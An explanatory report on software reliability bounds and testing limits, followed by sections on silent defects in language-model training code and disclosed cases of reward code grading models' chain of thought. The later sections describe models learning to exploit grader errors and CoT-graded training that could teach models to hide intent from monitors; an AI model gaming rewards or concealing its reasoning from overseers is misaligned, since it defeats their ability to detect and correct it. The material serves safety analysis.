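Suppose that a defect has trigger rate r. The probability that it causes no failure in T hours of use, and so remains in the program, is e^(−rT). Its expected contribution to the failure rate after that time is its trigger rate multiplied by the probability that it is still there:

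r × e^(−rT)

If r is high, developers have almost certainly found and repaired the defect, while a defect with a very low r may well remain but will rarely matter. The contribution is largest in between, at r = 1/T, where the derivative of the expression with respect to r, e^(−rT) × (1 − rT), is zero. The contribution there is 1/(eT), where e is about 2.718. The table shows the result for 10,000 hours of use.

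| Average time for the defect to cause a failure | Chance that it survives 10,000 hours | Expected failures per million hours afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | Practically 0 | Practically 0 |
| 1,000 hours | 0.005% | 0.05 |
| 10,000 hours | 37% | 37 |
| 100,000 hours | 90% | 9 |
| 1,000,000 hours | 99% | 1 |

No defect can contribute more than 1/(eT), so N defects can contribute at most

N / (eT)

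For a program with 300 residual defects, about as many as engineers later found in the Shuttle software of 1986, the limit on the failure rate after 10,000 hours of use is 300 / (2.718 × 10,000), or about 0.011 failures an hour. That is one failure every 90 hours. If 2% of the defects are critical, as in the Shuttle's ascent and entry software, the limit for those six is one failure in about 4,500 hours.

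The true rate is probably lower, because a program reaches the limit only if every defect has a trigger rate of exactly 1/T. Bishop and Bloomfield calculate that if the trigger rates were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over five orders of magnitude, the failure rate would be about a quarter of the limit, or 0.0026 an hour in this example. Their later paper, *Using a Log-normal Failure Rate Distribution for Worst Case Bound Reliability Prediction*, cites research suggesting that trigger rates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, and uses that distribution to derive a less pessimistic limit.

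Some of the assumptions matter more than others. A faulty repair replaces one defect with another that has not yet been exposed to any use, but after enough further use the limit for the new defect approaches the limit for the old one. If developers need to see d failures before they can diagnose a defect, the limit is d times as high. With five failures per defect, it would be 0.055 an hour instead of 0.011. A silent defect is much worse because nobody notices its failures or repairs it, so further use does not lower the failure rate.

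Bishop and Bloomfield compared the limit with records of real failures. In an experiment on three programs with 31 known defects between them, most of the times to failure were longer than the minimum implied by the limit. One was far shorter because a repair had introduced a defect. For a type of telephone switch, the average time to failure was sometimes more than ten times the minimum, but it fell again after extensive use, apparently because companies were installing switches at new sites. These results are encouraging, but they are not true predictions, because the researchers already knew how many defects had turned up, and for the switch they assumed that the real number was 50% higher.

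The limit is inversely proportional to the hours of use, so lowering it tenfold takes ten times as many hours. Actual improvement can be even slower. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) analysed data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. If the limit's assumptions held, this program must have started with at least 190 defects, and at least 60 remained after the 130th failure.

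For airliners, the required hours of use are impractical. Even a program with only one defect left would need about 370 million hours of use to bring the limit on its failure rate down to one failure in a billion hours.

### What failure-free testing can show

Developers can also test a finished program and see whether it fails at all. If the probability of failure is p on each trial, the probability of passing n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A program with a higher p has less than a 5% chance of passing all n trials. After n trials without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

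For example, 300 successful trials show that the probability of failure is below 1%. The Shuttle made 135 flights without a software error killing a crew, which puts the probability of such an error below about 1 in 45 per flight. To confirm NASA's estimate of 1 in 4,400 for ascent, the Shuttle would have had to fly about 13,200 times.

The same rule applies to hours of operation. To show that the failure rate is below one in a billion hours, a tester needs 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single copy of the program. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces a table from the international safety standard IEC 61508 that gives the same number. Showing this with 99% confidence requires 4.6 billion hours.

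Even a large fleet's record is not enough to show that software causes less than one catastrophe in a billion hours. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) reports that aircraft of the Airbus A320 series had made more than 62 million flights. If software caused no catastrophe on any of them, the probability of one is below about 1 in 21 million per flight. This is strong evidence of safety, but flights would have to average about two days for it to meet that target. The software also changed during those years, so no single version made all the flights.

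Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe after watching a program run without failure. If the observer starts with no opinion about its reliability, the probability that it will survive another t hours after t₀ failure-free ones is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failing, the program has a 50% chance of surviving another 1,000 but only about a 0.1% chance of surviving another million. An observer who starts with good reasons to trust the program can be more confident, but most of that confidence then has to come from those reasons rather than from the test. In one example, a tester who has time for only 1,000 hours and wants to conclude that the program has an even chance of running for a million hours without failing essentially has to believe this before the test begins.

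### Attempts to avoid such long tests

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, looked for a quicker way to confirm that a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Running many copies at once shortens the test, but even with 10,000 copies the expected wait for a single failure is 114 years. They write that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

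Another approach is to use a reliability growth model, which fits a curve to the failures seen so far and predicts how reliable the program will be after more repairs. Butler and Finelli extended the trends for six programs from Nagel and Skrivan's experiment to the required reliability. Finding just the last defect that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. There is also little reason to trust a trend extended so far beyond the data.

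Testing faster than real time is more promising for slow systems. If a program receives one input a day in use and a tester can check an input in a tenth of a second, the test would take about 16 months. A flight-control program typically handles at least ten inputs a second, so it gains nothing at that testing speed. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) report in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that faster and cheaper computers have since made very extensive simulated testing possible. But this makes it more important to know whether the test equipment and oracle are trustworthy. If there is a 1% chance that the oracle accepts a dangerous output as correct, running a billion more tests with the same oracle does not reduce that chance.

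Developers could also have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version failed on one input in a million and the failures were independent, two of the three would fail together on about 3 inputs in a trillion. But separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than they would expect if the versions failed independently. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are harder to handle correctly, so if one version gets an input wrong, another is more likely to get it wrong too.

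It would also take too long to measure how often versions fail together. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and the versions fail together once in 10 million hours, far more often than they would if they were independent. A team that tested them for 100 years would probably never see a joint failure. It might then conclude that the versions were independent and estimate a failure rate hundreds of times too low. Multiple versions can still be worthwhile. Daniels and Tudor cite Les Hatton's later analysis of Knight and Leveson's data, in which a vote among three versions was 5 to 9 times as reliable as a single version.

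A good development process can also give confidence, but it would need a long record of success. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has produced a reliable enough program in each of n projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance of success in the next project at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next program is not reliable enough. They also warn that a mathematical proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match reality. Combining several kinds of evidence helps, but they doubt that it could close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

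Littlewood and Strigini advised designing systems so that less depends on the software. They cited guidelines for the British nuclear industry, which did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands, so other protection had to provide the rest of the safety. People have since quoted that number as a general limit on what anyone can demonstrate about software. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini objected that they had never proposed a general limit, because the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

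### The probability that there is no relevant defect

Regulators approve airliner software even though nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate by testing. Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini propose an explanation of why this is reasonable, which builds on Littlewood and Strigini's earlier argument about testing. They argue that the reviews and tests DO-178C requires support a probability that the software contains no defect that could cause the failure in question. Software without such a defect will never fail in that way, however long it runs.

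Let p now be the probability that the software has no relevant defect, and q the probability that it fails on any one flight if it does have one. The probability of n flights without a failure is

p + (1 − p) × (1 − q)^n

The second part shrinks towards zero as n grows, but the first part stays the same. If p is 90% and q is 1 in 10,000, the chance of a failure on the first flight is 1 in 100,000. A program that certainly had a defect, and failed on 1 flight in 100,000, would have only about a 0.005% chance of completing a million flights without a failure. The software in the example has a 90% chance of completing them, because it has a 90% chance of having no relevant defect.

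Passengers would not accept a 10% chance of flying with dangerous software, so regulators also need evidence that q is low. Flight tests provide little of it. Rushby and colleagues assume about 1,000 test flights, whereas the aircraft of one type might make 100 million to a billion flights in total. They suggest that confidence can grow in stages. Only a few aircraft fly in the first six months, so the tests only have to support a prediction about relatively few flights. If nothing goes wrong, those flights become evidence for the next six months, when the fleet is larger.

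This works reasonably well if p is high. With p at 90% and the least favourable value of q, the software has at least a 97% chance of completing a stage without failure if the stage has as many flights as it has already made. For a stage with ten times as many, the chance is at least 93%. However, the evidence for each later stage comes from flights with passengers on board.

The more serious difficulty is that nobody has measured p. Rushby and colleagues propose asking certifiers to imagine 100 systems that met a group of DO-178C objectives and estimate how many would ever fail because of a defect that those objectives should have prevented. Another option is to count systems that have never had such a failure in service. They acknowledge that both methods have weaknesses. Littlewood and Strigini agree that good engineering practice is evidence that software is perfect, not that it has a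 particular failure rate. But they complain that the industry does not collect the necessary data, such as how often a "proved" property turns out to be false.

Defect densities provide a rough check. If critical defects occur at random and a program contains m of them on average, the probability that it has none is e^(−m). With 300 residual defects, 2% of them critical, m is 6 and the probability is only about 0.2%. For that probability to reach 99%, m has to be about 0.01. A 100 KLOC program with the same critical fraction would then need a residual density of 0.005 defects per KLOC, an eighth of the rate that Praxis reported for its banking software. The requirement is somewhat less strict if defects cluster, because more programs then have none. It is also easier to meet for a small program or one in which very few defects are critical.

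An aircraft also depends on many pieces of software. In an earlier calculation for a fleet, Rushby assumed 100 potentially catastrophic failures on each aircraft. If the software behind each had an independent 99% chance of containing no relevant defect, the chance that all of it was free of such defects would be 37%. Raising that chance to 99% would require p to be 99.99% in each case. Rushby and colleagues explain how assurance could justify confidence in an airliner, but their argument needs values of p that nobody has yet shown to be realistic.

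### When future use differs from past use

All of these calculations assume that future use will resemble the use that produced the evidence, except when the software has no relevant defect. Daniels and Tudor consider this assumption unjustified for most software. They describe a program that adds 1 to a counter every time it runs. The counter can go no higher than 65,535, after which it returns to zero and the program produces a wrong answer. A tester who saw 65,535 correct runs would conclude from the 3/n rule that the chance of failure was below about 1 in 22,000, but the next run would be certain to fail.

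Their second example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run correctly for about 35,000 hours. The 3/n rule would then put the chance of failure on the next day at no more than about 0.2%, but the program would fail because that day would be 29 February 2020. The same problem led to the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket. Its developers had reused software from Ariane 4, and a small change in how the rocket used it caused the failure.

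Daniels and Tudor infer that many reliability models do not deserve confidence, and DO-178C states a similar view of methods that predict reliability from development data. But Daniels and Tudor's examples do not show that the mathematics is wrong. The date is one of the program's inputs, and four years without a leap day are not a representative sample of dates. In practice, software can depend on its surroundings in ways that nobody has listed, so a tester may not know that a sample is unrepresentative.

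Running many copies in parallel can hide the same kind of mistake. A million copies that each run for an hour provide a million hours of evidence, but they cannot expose a defect that appears only in the second hour. Butler and Finelli's 10,000 copies would have this weakness too, although each would run for much longer.

Bishop and Bloomfield show that changes in use average out in their limit if the program keeps returning to the same modes. Suppose the program with 300 defects has ten modes of use, with 30 defects in each, and spends 1,000 hours in each mode. The limit in each mode is then 30 / (2.718 × 1,000), or about 0.011 failures an hour, as before. When the program enters a new mode, however, T is zero for the defects there, so the formula gives no limit. After the first hour in that mode, the limit is 11 failures an hour, which is useless as a guarantee. The Shuttle's 1987 guidance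 defect was an example of a defect in a new mode, since only a new mission's settings activated it.

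## Defects found in code that trains language models

Bishop and Bloomfield's limit on a program's failure rate assumes that developers notice every failure and repair the defect behind it. Developers of training code often can't, because a run with a serious defect may finish normally and produce a model that works fairly well, and they have no correct model to compare it with. Researchers have therefore had to search for such defects, mostly in public software. AI companies have also disclosed a few from their own code. The ones that matter most for alignment allowed rewards to depend on text that developers usually try to leave ungraded.

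### Why training hides defects

A language model contains billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In each training step, the software feeds the model text and calculates the loss, which measures how badly the model predicted each token (a word or part of a word). It then calculates the gradient, which describes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. A part of the software called the optimizer uses the gradient to adjust the weights. Engineers mainly watch the loss, which falls as the model learns.

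The loss can also fall when the software is faulty. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system that Amazon uses to check training software before long runs. In one example, the code that loaded gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, swapped the rows and columns of some of the model's tables of weights. The tables were square, so they kept the right shape and no check rejected them. Training started at a loss of 17.08 instead of 1.48. With the correct weights, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 23% (e^−1.48). With the scrambled weights, it gave about 1 in 26 million, which is much worse than a random guess. But training improves whatever weights it starts from, so the loss fell and the run passed Amazon's check for stable training.

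An engineer who knew the usual starting loss would have noticed this mistake. Smaller mistakes are harder to notice because even correct code gives results that vary between runs. Wen and colleagues cite an experiment in which identical training runs differed in accuracy by up to 2.9 percentage points, even with the same random seed (the number from which a program generates its random choices). A defect that lowered accuracy by one point could easily go unnoticed amid this variation.

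Repeating a large training run to check it is usually too expensive. Training BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, took 384 GPUs (the chips that do most of the calculation) three and a half months. Finding failures late is also expensive. Wen and colleagues mention a Microsoft platform where failures that appeared only during a model's evaluation made up 24% of a sample of program failures but used 81% of the sample's GPU time.

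People also tend to look harder for mistakes when a result is disappointing. If a defect removes some of the examples that teach a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the model still does well on tests of mathematics and programming, its developers have little reason to suspect the code. To notice the defect, they would need an evaluation that measures refusals and has no serious defects of its own.

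### Defects that users report

In *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) classified 308 resolved defects in three of the distributed-training libraries, or frameworks, that companies use for large models: 168 in Microsoft's DeepSpeed, 131 in HPC-AI Tech's Colossal-AI and 9 in NVIDIA's Megatron-LM. They included a defect only if the developers had labelled the report as a bug, closed it and linked it to a change in the code. The low number for Megatron-LM may therefore reflect how its developers handle reports more than its quality.

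The three most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect results and failures to build or install the software. The main causes were ordinary mistakes, such as calling a library function wrongly, implementing a method incorrectly, choosing a bad configuration value or forgetting to check a precondition. More defects generally appeared during training than when people used a finished model.

Some of the defects that produced incorrect results could easily escape notice because they would not necessarily stop a run. In Colossal-AI, the code that supplied prompts did not move on to the next batch, so a run would keep loading the same prompts. DeepSpeed updated the learning rate, which controls how far each step moves the weights, only after the optimizer had used the default value.

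Yu and colleagues found that 48% of repairs changed no more than ten lines, while 20% changed more than 50. Finding the cause was often the hard part. In one case, an error appeared only when someone trained a large model on eight powerful GPUs with 1,024 GB of memory. When another user tried to reproduce it on weaker hardware, the program got stuck for an hour.

Ma, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Bugs in Modern Distributed Deep Learning Systems*, examined 849 other reports about the same three frameworks. They excluded problems that developers had solved by changing the frameworks' own code, so most of their sample concerns how people install, configure and use the frameworks. About a quarter of the problems occurred during installation or import, and managing versions and dependencies solved 37% of the cases. Together, the two studies suggest that a framework can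 be correct and still fail because someone combined it with the wrong version of another library.

Neither study focuses on reinforcement learning software, although that software can inherit defects from the frameworks it uses. For example, OpenRLHF, a toolkit for training models on human preferences, crashed during training because DeepSpeed lacked a necessary attribute.

The clearest figure for silent defects in reported data comes from an older study by Chen and colleagues, which Wen and colleagues cite. Of 1,000 fixed defects in four general deep-learning frameworks, 24.3% produced incorrect results without a crash. Some of those results must have looked wrong to somebody, or nobody would have fixed the defects, so the figure is too high for strictly silent defects, which leave every watched measurement normal. It could also be much too low as an estimate of their share among all defects,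 because the defects that are hardest to notice are never reported. None of these studies divides its count by the amount of code, so they don't provide a defect density.

### What a deliberate search found

In September and October 2026, Wen and colleagues tested three frameworks with five open models, in 13 combinations, rather than waiting for defects to be reported. An AI coding agent ran the checks, a second agent rebuilt each finding from the raw records, and a person confirmed it. They found 61 problems, or nearly five per combination, and 32 of the 61 were silent. They counted a problem twice if the same cause appeared in two frameworks.

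| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| The training text, or the choice of tokens to learn from, differed from the official format | 12 | 11 |
| A layer failed when engineers split it across GPUs, packed documents together or used different low-level code | 14 | 6 |
| Training failed at particular text lengths | 9 | 1 |
| The optimizer lost or misapplied updates | 7 | 4 |
| A resumed run did not match its saved state | 5 | 5 |
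| Converting the model between file formats altered it | 10 | 5 |
| Jobs on several machines hung or failed to start | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 32 |

Engineers have no known correct output to compare a trained model against, but they do for many of the steps that produce it. For instance, the checking software fills every weight with NaN ("not a number") before loading a model, so any weight the loader skips is still NaN afterwards. To test the code that exports a model, the engineers train for one step with a learning rate of zero. This must leave the model unchanged, so the exported weights should match the originals exactly.

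The gradient is harder to check because rounding causes small differences. Wen and colleagues compare the framework's gradient g with a reference gradient g_ref, which they calculate more precisely with the model's original code:

s = ‖g − g_ref‖ / ‖g_ref‖

Here ‖ ‖ is the overall size of a list of numbers, so s is the relative error. The noise level is either how much two identical runs differ or how much lower precision changes the reference, whichever is larger. A part of the model fails the check if s is more than four times the noise level.

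In runs without known defects, s reached at most 3.44 times the noise, compared with at least 4.35 times in steps that had a known defect and failed. The gap between the two groups is narrow, and the second group contains only steps that failed, so these figures don't measure how often a defect has a smaller effect and passes.

Several of the silent problems show how a mistake can affect a model without stopping its training:

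- In GLM-5.3-Flash, the code that selects which tokens to learn from left out the token that ends a reply. The model therefore learned to write answers but had no training in when to stop.
- In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, eight GPUs had already added up their shares of a gradient when a defect made the software add the totals together again. Some weights received eight times the correct gradient.
- After an interruption, the optimizer of GLM-5.3-Flash did not restore its count of completed steps. The loss then differed by up to 3.7% from that of an uninterrupted run, whereas repeated uninterrupted runs differed by at most 0.02%.
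- One configuration saved memory by storing weights in a format called bf16 and updating them directly. In a sample of weights that should have changed in a step, 92% stayed the same.

The last problem is that rounding can cancel small weight updates. In bf16, a weight of about 0.02 can change only in steps of about 0.00012. With a learning rate of 0.000005, a typical update is far smaller than half that step, so rounding returns the weight to its old value. The smallest weights can still change, which may be why the loss looked normal.

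Wen and colleagues also ran complete training recipes and checked whether each run was stable and followed its settings. These checks were the first to find 21 problems, only one of which was silent. The researchers first found 29 of the 32 silent problems by comparing individual parts with a reference. At least 16 of the 32 were in runs that passed the checks on whole runs, so a team that judged its code only by whether training went smoothly would have missed them.

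Here, 52% of the defects were silent, about twice the 24.3% in the older study. This may be because a deliberate search finds defects that users never report. But these models were also newly released, and 28 of the 61 problems were in parts specific to a model, such as an unusual kind of layer. Code that thousands of people had used for years might contain fewer silent problems.

Amazon's engineers evaluated a system they had built, and they searched only for defects their methods could reveal. The gradient check can't find a mistake in code that the framework shares with the reference. None of the checks they list examines a reward, so their results aren't direct evidence about the graders and reward models in alignment code, although these may run on the same frameworks.

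### The BLOOM defect

The best-documented silent defect in a large run occurred in 2022, when Hugging Face and its partners were training BLOOM. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training with Confidence*, describe it:

1. The engineers split most of the model's layers into parts and put each part on a different GPU. They did not split some small layers, called LayerNorm layers, so several GPUs each held a full copy.
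2. DeepSpeed's optimizer was supposed to scale down very large gradients, which is called clipping. A defect made it clip the gradients of the unsplit layers on the first GPU only.
3. The copies of these layers therefore received different updates and slowly drifted apart.
4. Each GPU continued to train with its own copy, so the loss and accuracy looked normal.
5. To use the finished model, the engineers would have to merge copies that should have been identical but no longer were.

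The team noticed the problem after ten days, while investigating another error. Accounts of what followed differ. The paper states in one passage that developers needed 12 days to diagnose and fix the defect, and in another that they spent 9 additional days merging the weights and limiting the damage. The conference slides by Jiang, Zhou and colleagues give four days for diagnosis and repair.

In a small language model trained with the same defect, merging the mismatched copies raised the loss on test data by 2.7% after 2,000 steps and by 4.7% after 4,000. Because the damage was growing, a team that discovered the defect only at the end of a long run could have been much worse off. BLOOM's engineers found it by luck, when an unrelated problem made them look.

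### TrainCheck and rules learned from good runs

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues at the University of Michigan collected 88 silent errors with known causes: 70 from GitHub, 16 from discussion forums and 2 from reports on large training runs. User code and frameworks each caused 32% of the errors, mathematical operations and hardware 12% each, and compilers 8%. The researchers chose well-documented errors, so these percentages may not hold for silent errors in general. Their definition of a silent error is also broader than the strict one, because it includes cases in which a model visibly stops learning.

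They concluded that engineers should watch more specific behaviour than the loss, and built a program called TrainCheck to do this. It looks for rules that correct training should always follow, which programmers call invariants. In BLOOM's case, the rule would be that copies of an unsplit layer must stay identical. Writing such rules by hand would be slow, and they would soon be out of date, so TrainCheck infers them from examples of good training code:

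1. It runs an example and records calls to library functions, changes to the model and optimizer, and the circumstances of each, such as the training step and the GPU.
2. It proposes possible rules from a small set of templates. One template requires two values to be equal, another requires function calls to occur in a certain order, and another requires one event to happen during another.
3. It compares each proposed rule with the recordings and separates the cases that obey it from those that don't.
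4. It looks for conditions that distinguish the two groups. If it finds none, it discards the rule.

For instance, the rule "weights on different GPUs are equal" is false in most cases because most layers are split across GPUs. In the recordings for BLOOM's rule, only one pair of weights matched for every 38 that did not, so a method that kept only rules with strong statistical support would have discarded the rule. TrainCheck found that the matching weights were all marked as unsplit, and kept the rule only for weights with that mark.

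It learned this rule from a run on two GPUs, although the original training used 384. That run also used a different optimizer from the one with the defect. Developers can therefore learn rules from small, well-tested programs and apply them to large new ones. None of the examples in the evaluation needed more than four GPUs or 100 training steps.

The researchers tested TrainCheck on 20 real silent errors they had reproduced, 14 of which were not in their earlier collection. It detected 18 of them, each within one training step of the defect taking effect. In the reproduction of the BLOOM defect, clipping first occurred in the second step and TrainCheck reported a violation in the third. Its reports identified the exact cause in 10 of the 18 cases and came close in the other 8.

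Methods that look for spikes, trends and anomalies in the loss and similar measurements detected only 2 of the 20 errors, both cases in which the model had stopped learning completely. Two research tools that check the shapes of data detected one. These results are strong evidence that monitoring the loss is a poor way to find silent errors. However, the researchers used fixed settings for the spike, trend and anomaly detectors, and a team that tuned them for its own runs might do somewhat better.

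TrainCheck missed one error that made a run stop too early and another that corrupted the saved copy of a model. It does not record the ordinary variables involved, because doing so would slow training too much. The 90% detection rate also applies only to a collection of errors that the researchers could reproduce, so it is not a removal efficiency for all silent defects.

TrainCheck also helped to diagnose six errors in popular libraries. Users had already reported the symptoms but did not know the causes. Diagnosing such errors is useful, though easier than finding errors that nobody suspected.

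*TTrace* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model for one step on a single GPU, where the code is simpler, and uses the values inside each layer as the reference for checking the version that runs on many GPUs. It detected 11 known silent defects in Megatron-LM and 3 new ones. In one of them, splitting a table across GPUs made the software look up the wrong entries for some words. An engineer watching the loss would have needed 4,000 steps, or more than six hours, to see a 3% difference.

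Rounding makes this comparison difficult too. Jiang, Fu and colleagues therefore run the single-GPU version twice, the second time with tiny random changes to its input, and measure how much the model amplifies them. Differences larger than this suggest a defect. But Wen and colleagues point out that comparing two versions can miss a mistake in new code that both share.

All these methods check whether the software carries out training correctly. If a grader gives the wrong score, an optimizer that works correctly can still train the model towards the wrong behaviour.

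### Mistakes in the reward

Mistakes in a reward differ from most other defects because the model can learn to exploit them. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders for tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and programming. It concludes that the outcome of training depends more on whether a model can exploit an error than on how often the error occurs.

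The review distinguishes between random and systematic errors. If a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, but makes a random mistake 10% of the time, right answers score 0.9 on average and wrong ones 0.1. Training still favours right answers, although the difference is 0.8 instead of 1 and learning may be slower.

Suppose a grader works perfectly except that it accepts any answer ending with a particular phrase. If only 1 answer in 1,000 ends that way at first, the grader is initially wrong at most 0.1% of the time. But those answers always receive the full reward, so training makes them more common. If their share doubled every round, they would make up more than half of all answers after nine rounds.

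In ordinary software, how often a defect is triggered depends on what users do. When reward code wrongly accepts a particular phrase, training itself raises the trigger rate, because the model learns to produce that phrase. The measured reward also rises, so a team that watches only the reward may conclude that training is going well. In a defect density, this defect counts the same as a random scoring mistake, although it could do far more damage.

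The harm also depends on whether the error lowers the grades of good answers or raises the grades of bad ones. A script that records every grade of 10 as a 1 would punish the best answers, so a model trained with it might learn to give answers that deserve a 9. This would reduce quality, but it would probably be less dangerous than a flaw that rewards deception.

### Rewards that depended on a model's reasoning

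Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Developers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, however, training favours reasoning that looks good to the grader. The model could learn to leave out those signs and behave just as badly. Developers therefore often try to keep the chain of thought away from the code that calculates rewards.

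Anthropic has disclosed several occasions on which its reward code had access to a model's chain of thought. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, an article by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses three of them. It criticises Anthropic's development process but praises the company for reporting the incidents.

The earliest incident involved Claude Opus 4. It seems to have happened because Anthropic's priorities were unclear on whether to avoid this kind of training. If so, the mistake was in the specification rather than the code.

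The next two were technical errors. One exposed the reasoning in less than 0.01% of Claude Opus 4.6's training samples, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic disclosed it in the model's system card, a document about its capabilities and safety. The other exposed the reasoning in about 8% of training episodes (individual attempts at a task) for Claude Mythos Preview, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to Redwood Research, this error went unnoticed for a long time.

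In a comment under the article, a reader quotes a statement, apparently from Anthropic, that the problem was limited to three kinds of task: using a computer's graphical interface, office work, and a small set of tasks in science and related subjects. If so, these defects cluster much as defects in ordinary software do.

Redwood argues that the larger error would have been easy to find. Someone could have read 100 random examples of the exact text that reached the reward code. If 8% of episodes were affected, the chance that none of the 100 would show the error is 0.92^100, or about 1 in 4,000. The reader would also have needed to know that the reasoning should not be there, and Redwood suspects that poor communication may have contributed.

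Reading random examples works much less well for rare errors. If an error affects 0.01% of examples, a sample of 100 has only about a 1% chance of containing one. By the 3/n rule, a reviewer would have to read about 30,000 examples to have a 95% chance of seeing the error. Redwood suggests concentrating some inspection on especially influential stages of training, such as the end.

The article also proposes an automatic test in which software takes a finished episode, changes only the reasoning and recalculates the reward. If the reward changes by more than its normal random variation, the reward code must be using the reasoning. This provides a test oracle even though nobody knows the correct reward, because the tester only needs to know that the two rewards should be equal. Redwood estimates that noticing the error would have taken a few hours and that a reasonably reliable process for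 preventing it would have taken one person about two weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, and the article calls its account of what happened inside Anthropic speculation.

The size of the errors' effect on the models is uncertain. Redwood says the errors significantly reduce its confidence in the chain of thought as a guide to a model's intentions. But one of its researchers guesses that accidental grading is not the main reason Anthropic's models seem to reveal less of their reasoning than OpenAI's. He thinks ordinary training has a larger effect, because the models sometimes reason in their answers, which graders are supposed to read. Measuring the effect of the errors directly would require an otherwise identical model trained without them.

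Redwood also notes that Anthropic's safety case for these models did not depend heavily on reading their reasoning, so the immediate danger was probably small. The same mistake would be much more serious if a company relied on the chain of thought to decide whether a dangerous model was safe to use.

In the same article, Redwood Research praised OpenAI for apparently preventing this problem, but OpenAI later turned out to have had it too. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the language models used as graders had access to the reasoning in some of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent models. OpenAI discovered the mistake after it built a system to detect such training automatically and ran it on records of earlier runs. Until then, the lack of known incidents had looked like good evidence of careful work, even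 to specialists.

### The disclosed cases

The table lists the main cases where a source explains both the defect and how people found it, along with Anthropic's two technical errors.

| Case | Defect | Effect | Discovery | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM, 2022 | The optimizer clipped gradients on only one GPU for unsplit layers | Copies of the layers drifted apart | Engineers were investigating another error | 10 days |
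| Megatron-LM | The software looked up wrong entries in a split table | The model received wrong values for some words | Comparison with training on one GPU | One step, versus more than 6 hours by watching the loss |
| gpt-oss-20b | The loader swapped rows and columns of weights | Training began from a scrambled model | An AI agent read the conversion code | While preparing the checks |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | The software skipped the token that ends a reply | The model had no training in when to stop | Comparison with the official text format | Before training |
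| Claude Opus 4.6 | Reward code had access to reasoning in under 0.01% of samples | Reasoning may be less revealing | – | By the time of the system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Reward code had access to reasoning in about 8% of episodes | Reasoning may be less revealing | – | "A long time", according to Redwood |
| Recent OpenAI models | Graders had access to reasoning in some training | Reasoning may be less revealing | An automatic scan of earlier runs | After the training runs |

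Outsiders can't calculate a defect rate from these cases because they don't know how much training code the companies have or how many defects the companies have found and kept private. Nobody knows how many defects remain undiscovered. The two companies that disclosed errors in their reward code may have more of them than their competitors, or they may have searched harder and been more willing to report what they found.

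## How AI companies write, change and check their training code

AI companies keep most of their training code private, so outsiders can't count its lines, changes or defects. But some companies have disclosed how they write and review code in general, and researchers have studied similar work elsewhere. Since early 2025, programmers have had AI models write much of their code, and they now change far more of it. AI models also do a growing share of the reviewing, because people can't keep up with the volume. It is unclear whether the resulting code has more defects per line.

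### How fast the code changes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. (Merging code adds it to the shared version that everyone uses.) The number stayed constant from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when the company's model, Claude, started to run code instead of only suggesting it.

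Anthropic warns that the eightfold increase in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. But quantity is useful for predicting defects. If engineers and their AI tools introduce as many defects per line as before, each engineer now adds eight times as many defects per day. Anthropic does not give the size of its codebase or separate figures for training code and product code.

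*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives absolute numbers for a different kind of company, a mid-sized firm that sells customer-support software and lets its programmers use AI coding tools without limits. Its codebase grew from about 4 million lines in 2024 to 6.5 million in 2026. In April 2026, its active programmers submitted an average of 44 pull requests each (proposed changes that colleagues can review before someone merges them). The median pull request changed 61 lines, which suggests that each programmer changed at least 2,700 lines a month. On a typical working day, a programmer there changed more lines than a Shuttle programmer changed in two years of work on the flight code.

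Programmers elsewhere have sped up too. Anthropic reports that GitHub, the site that hosts most of the world's software, recorded about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in all of 2025 and was recording 275 million a week by mid-2026.

### How much of it AI writes

Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The company's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimates include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking system misses some of Claude's work and other automatic tools produced some of the remaining lines.

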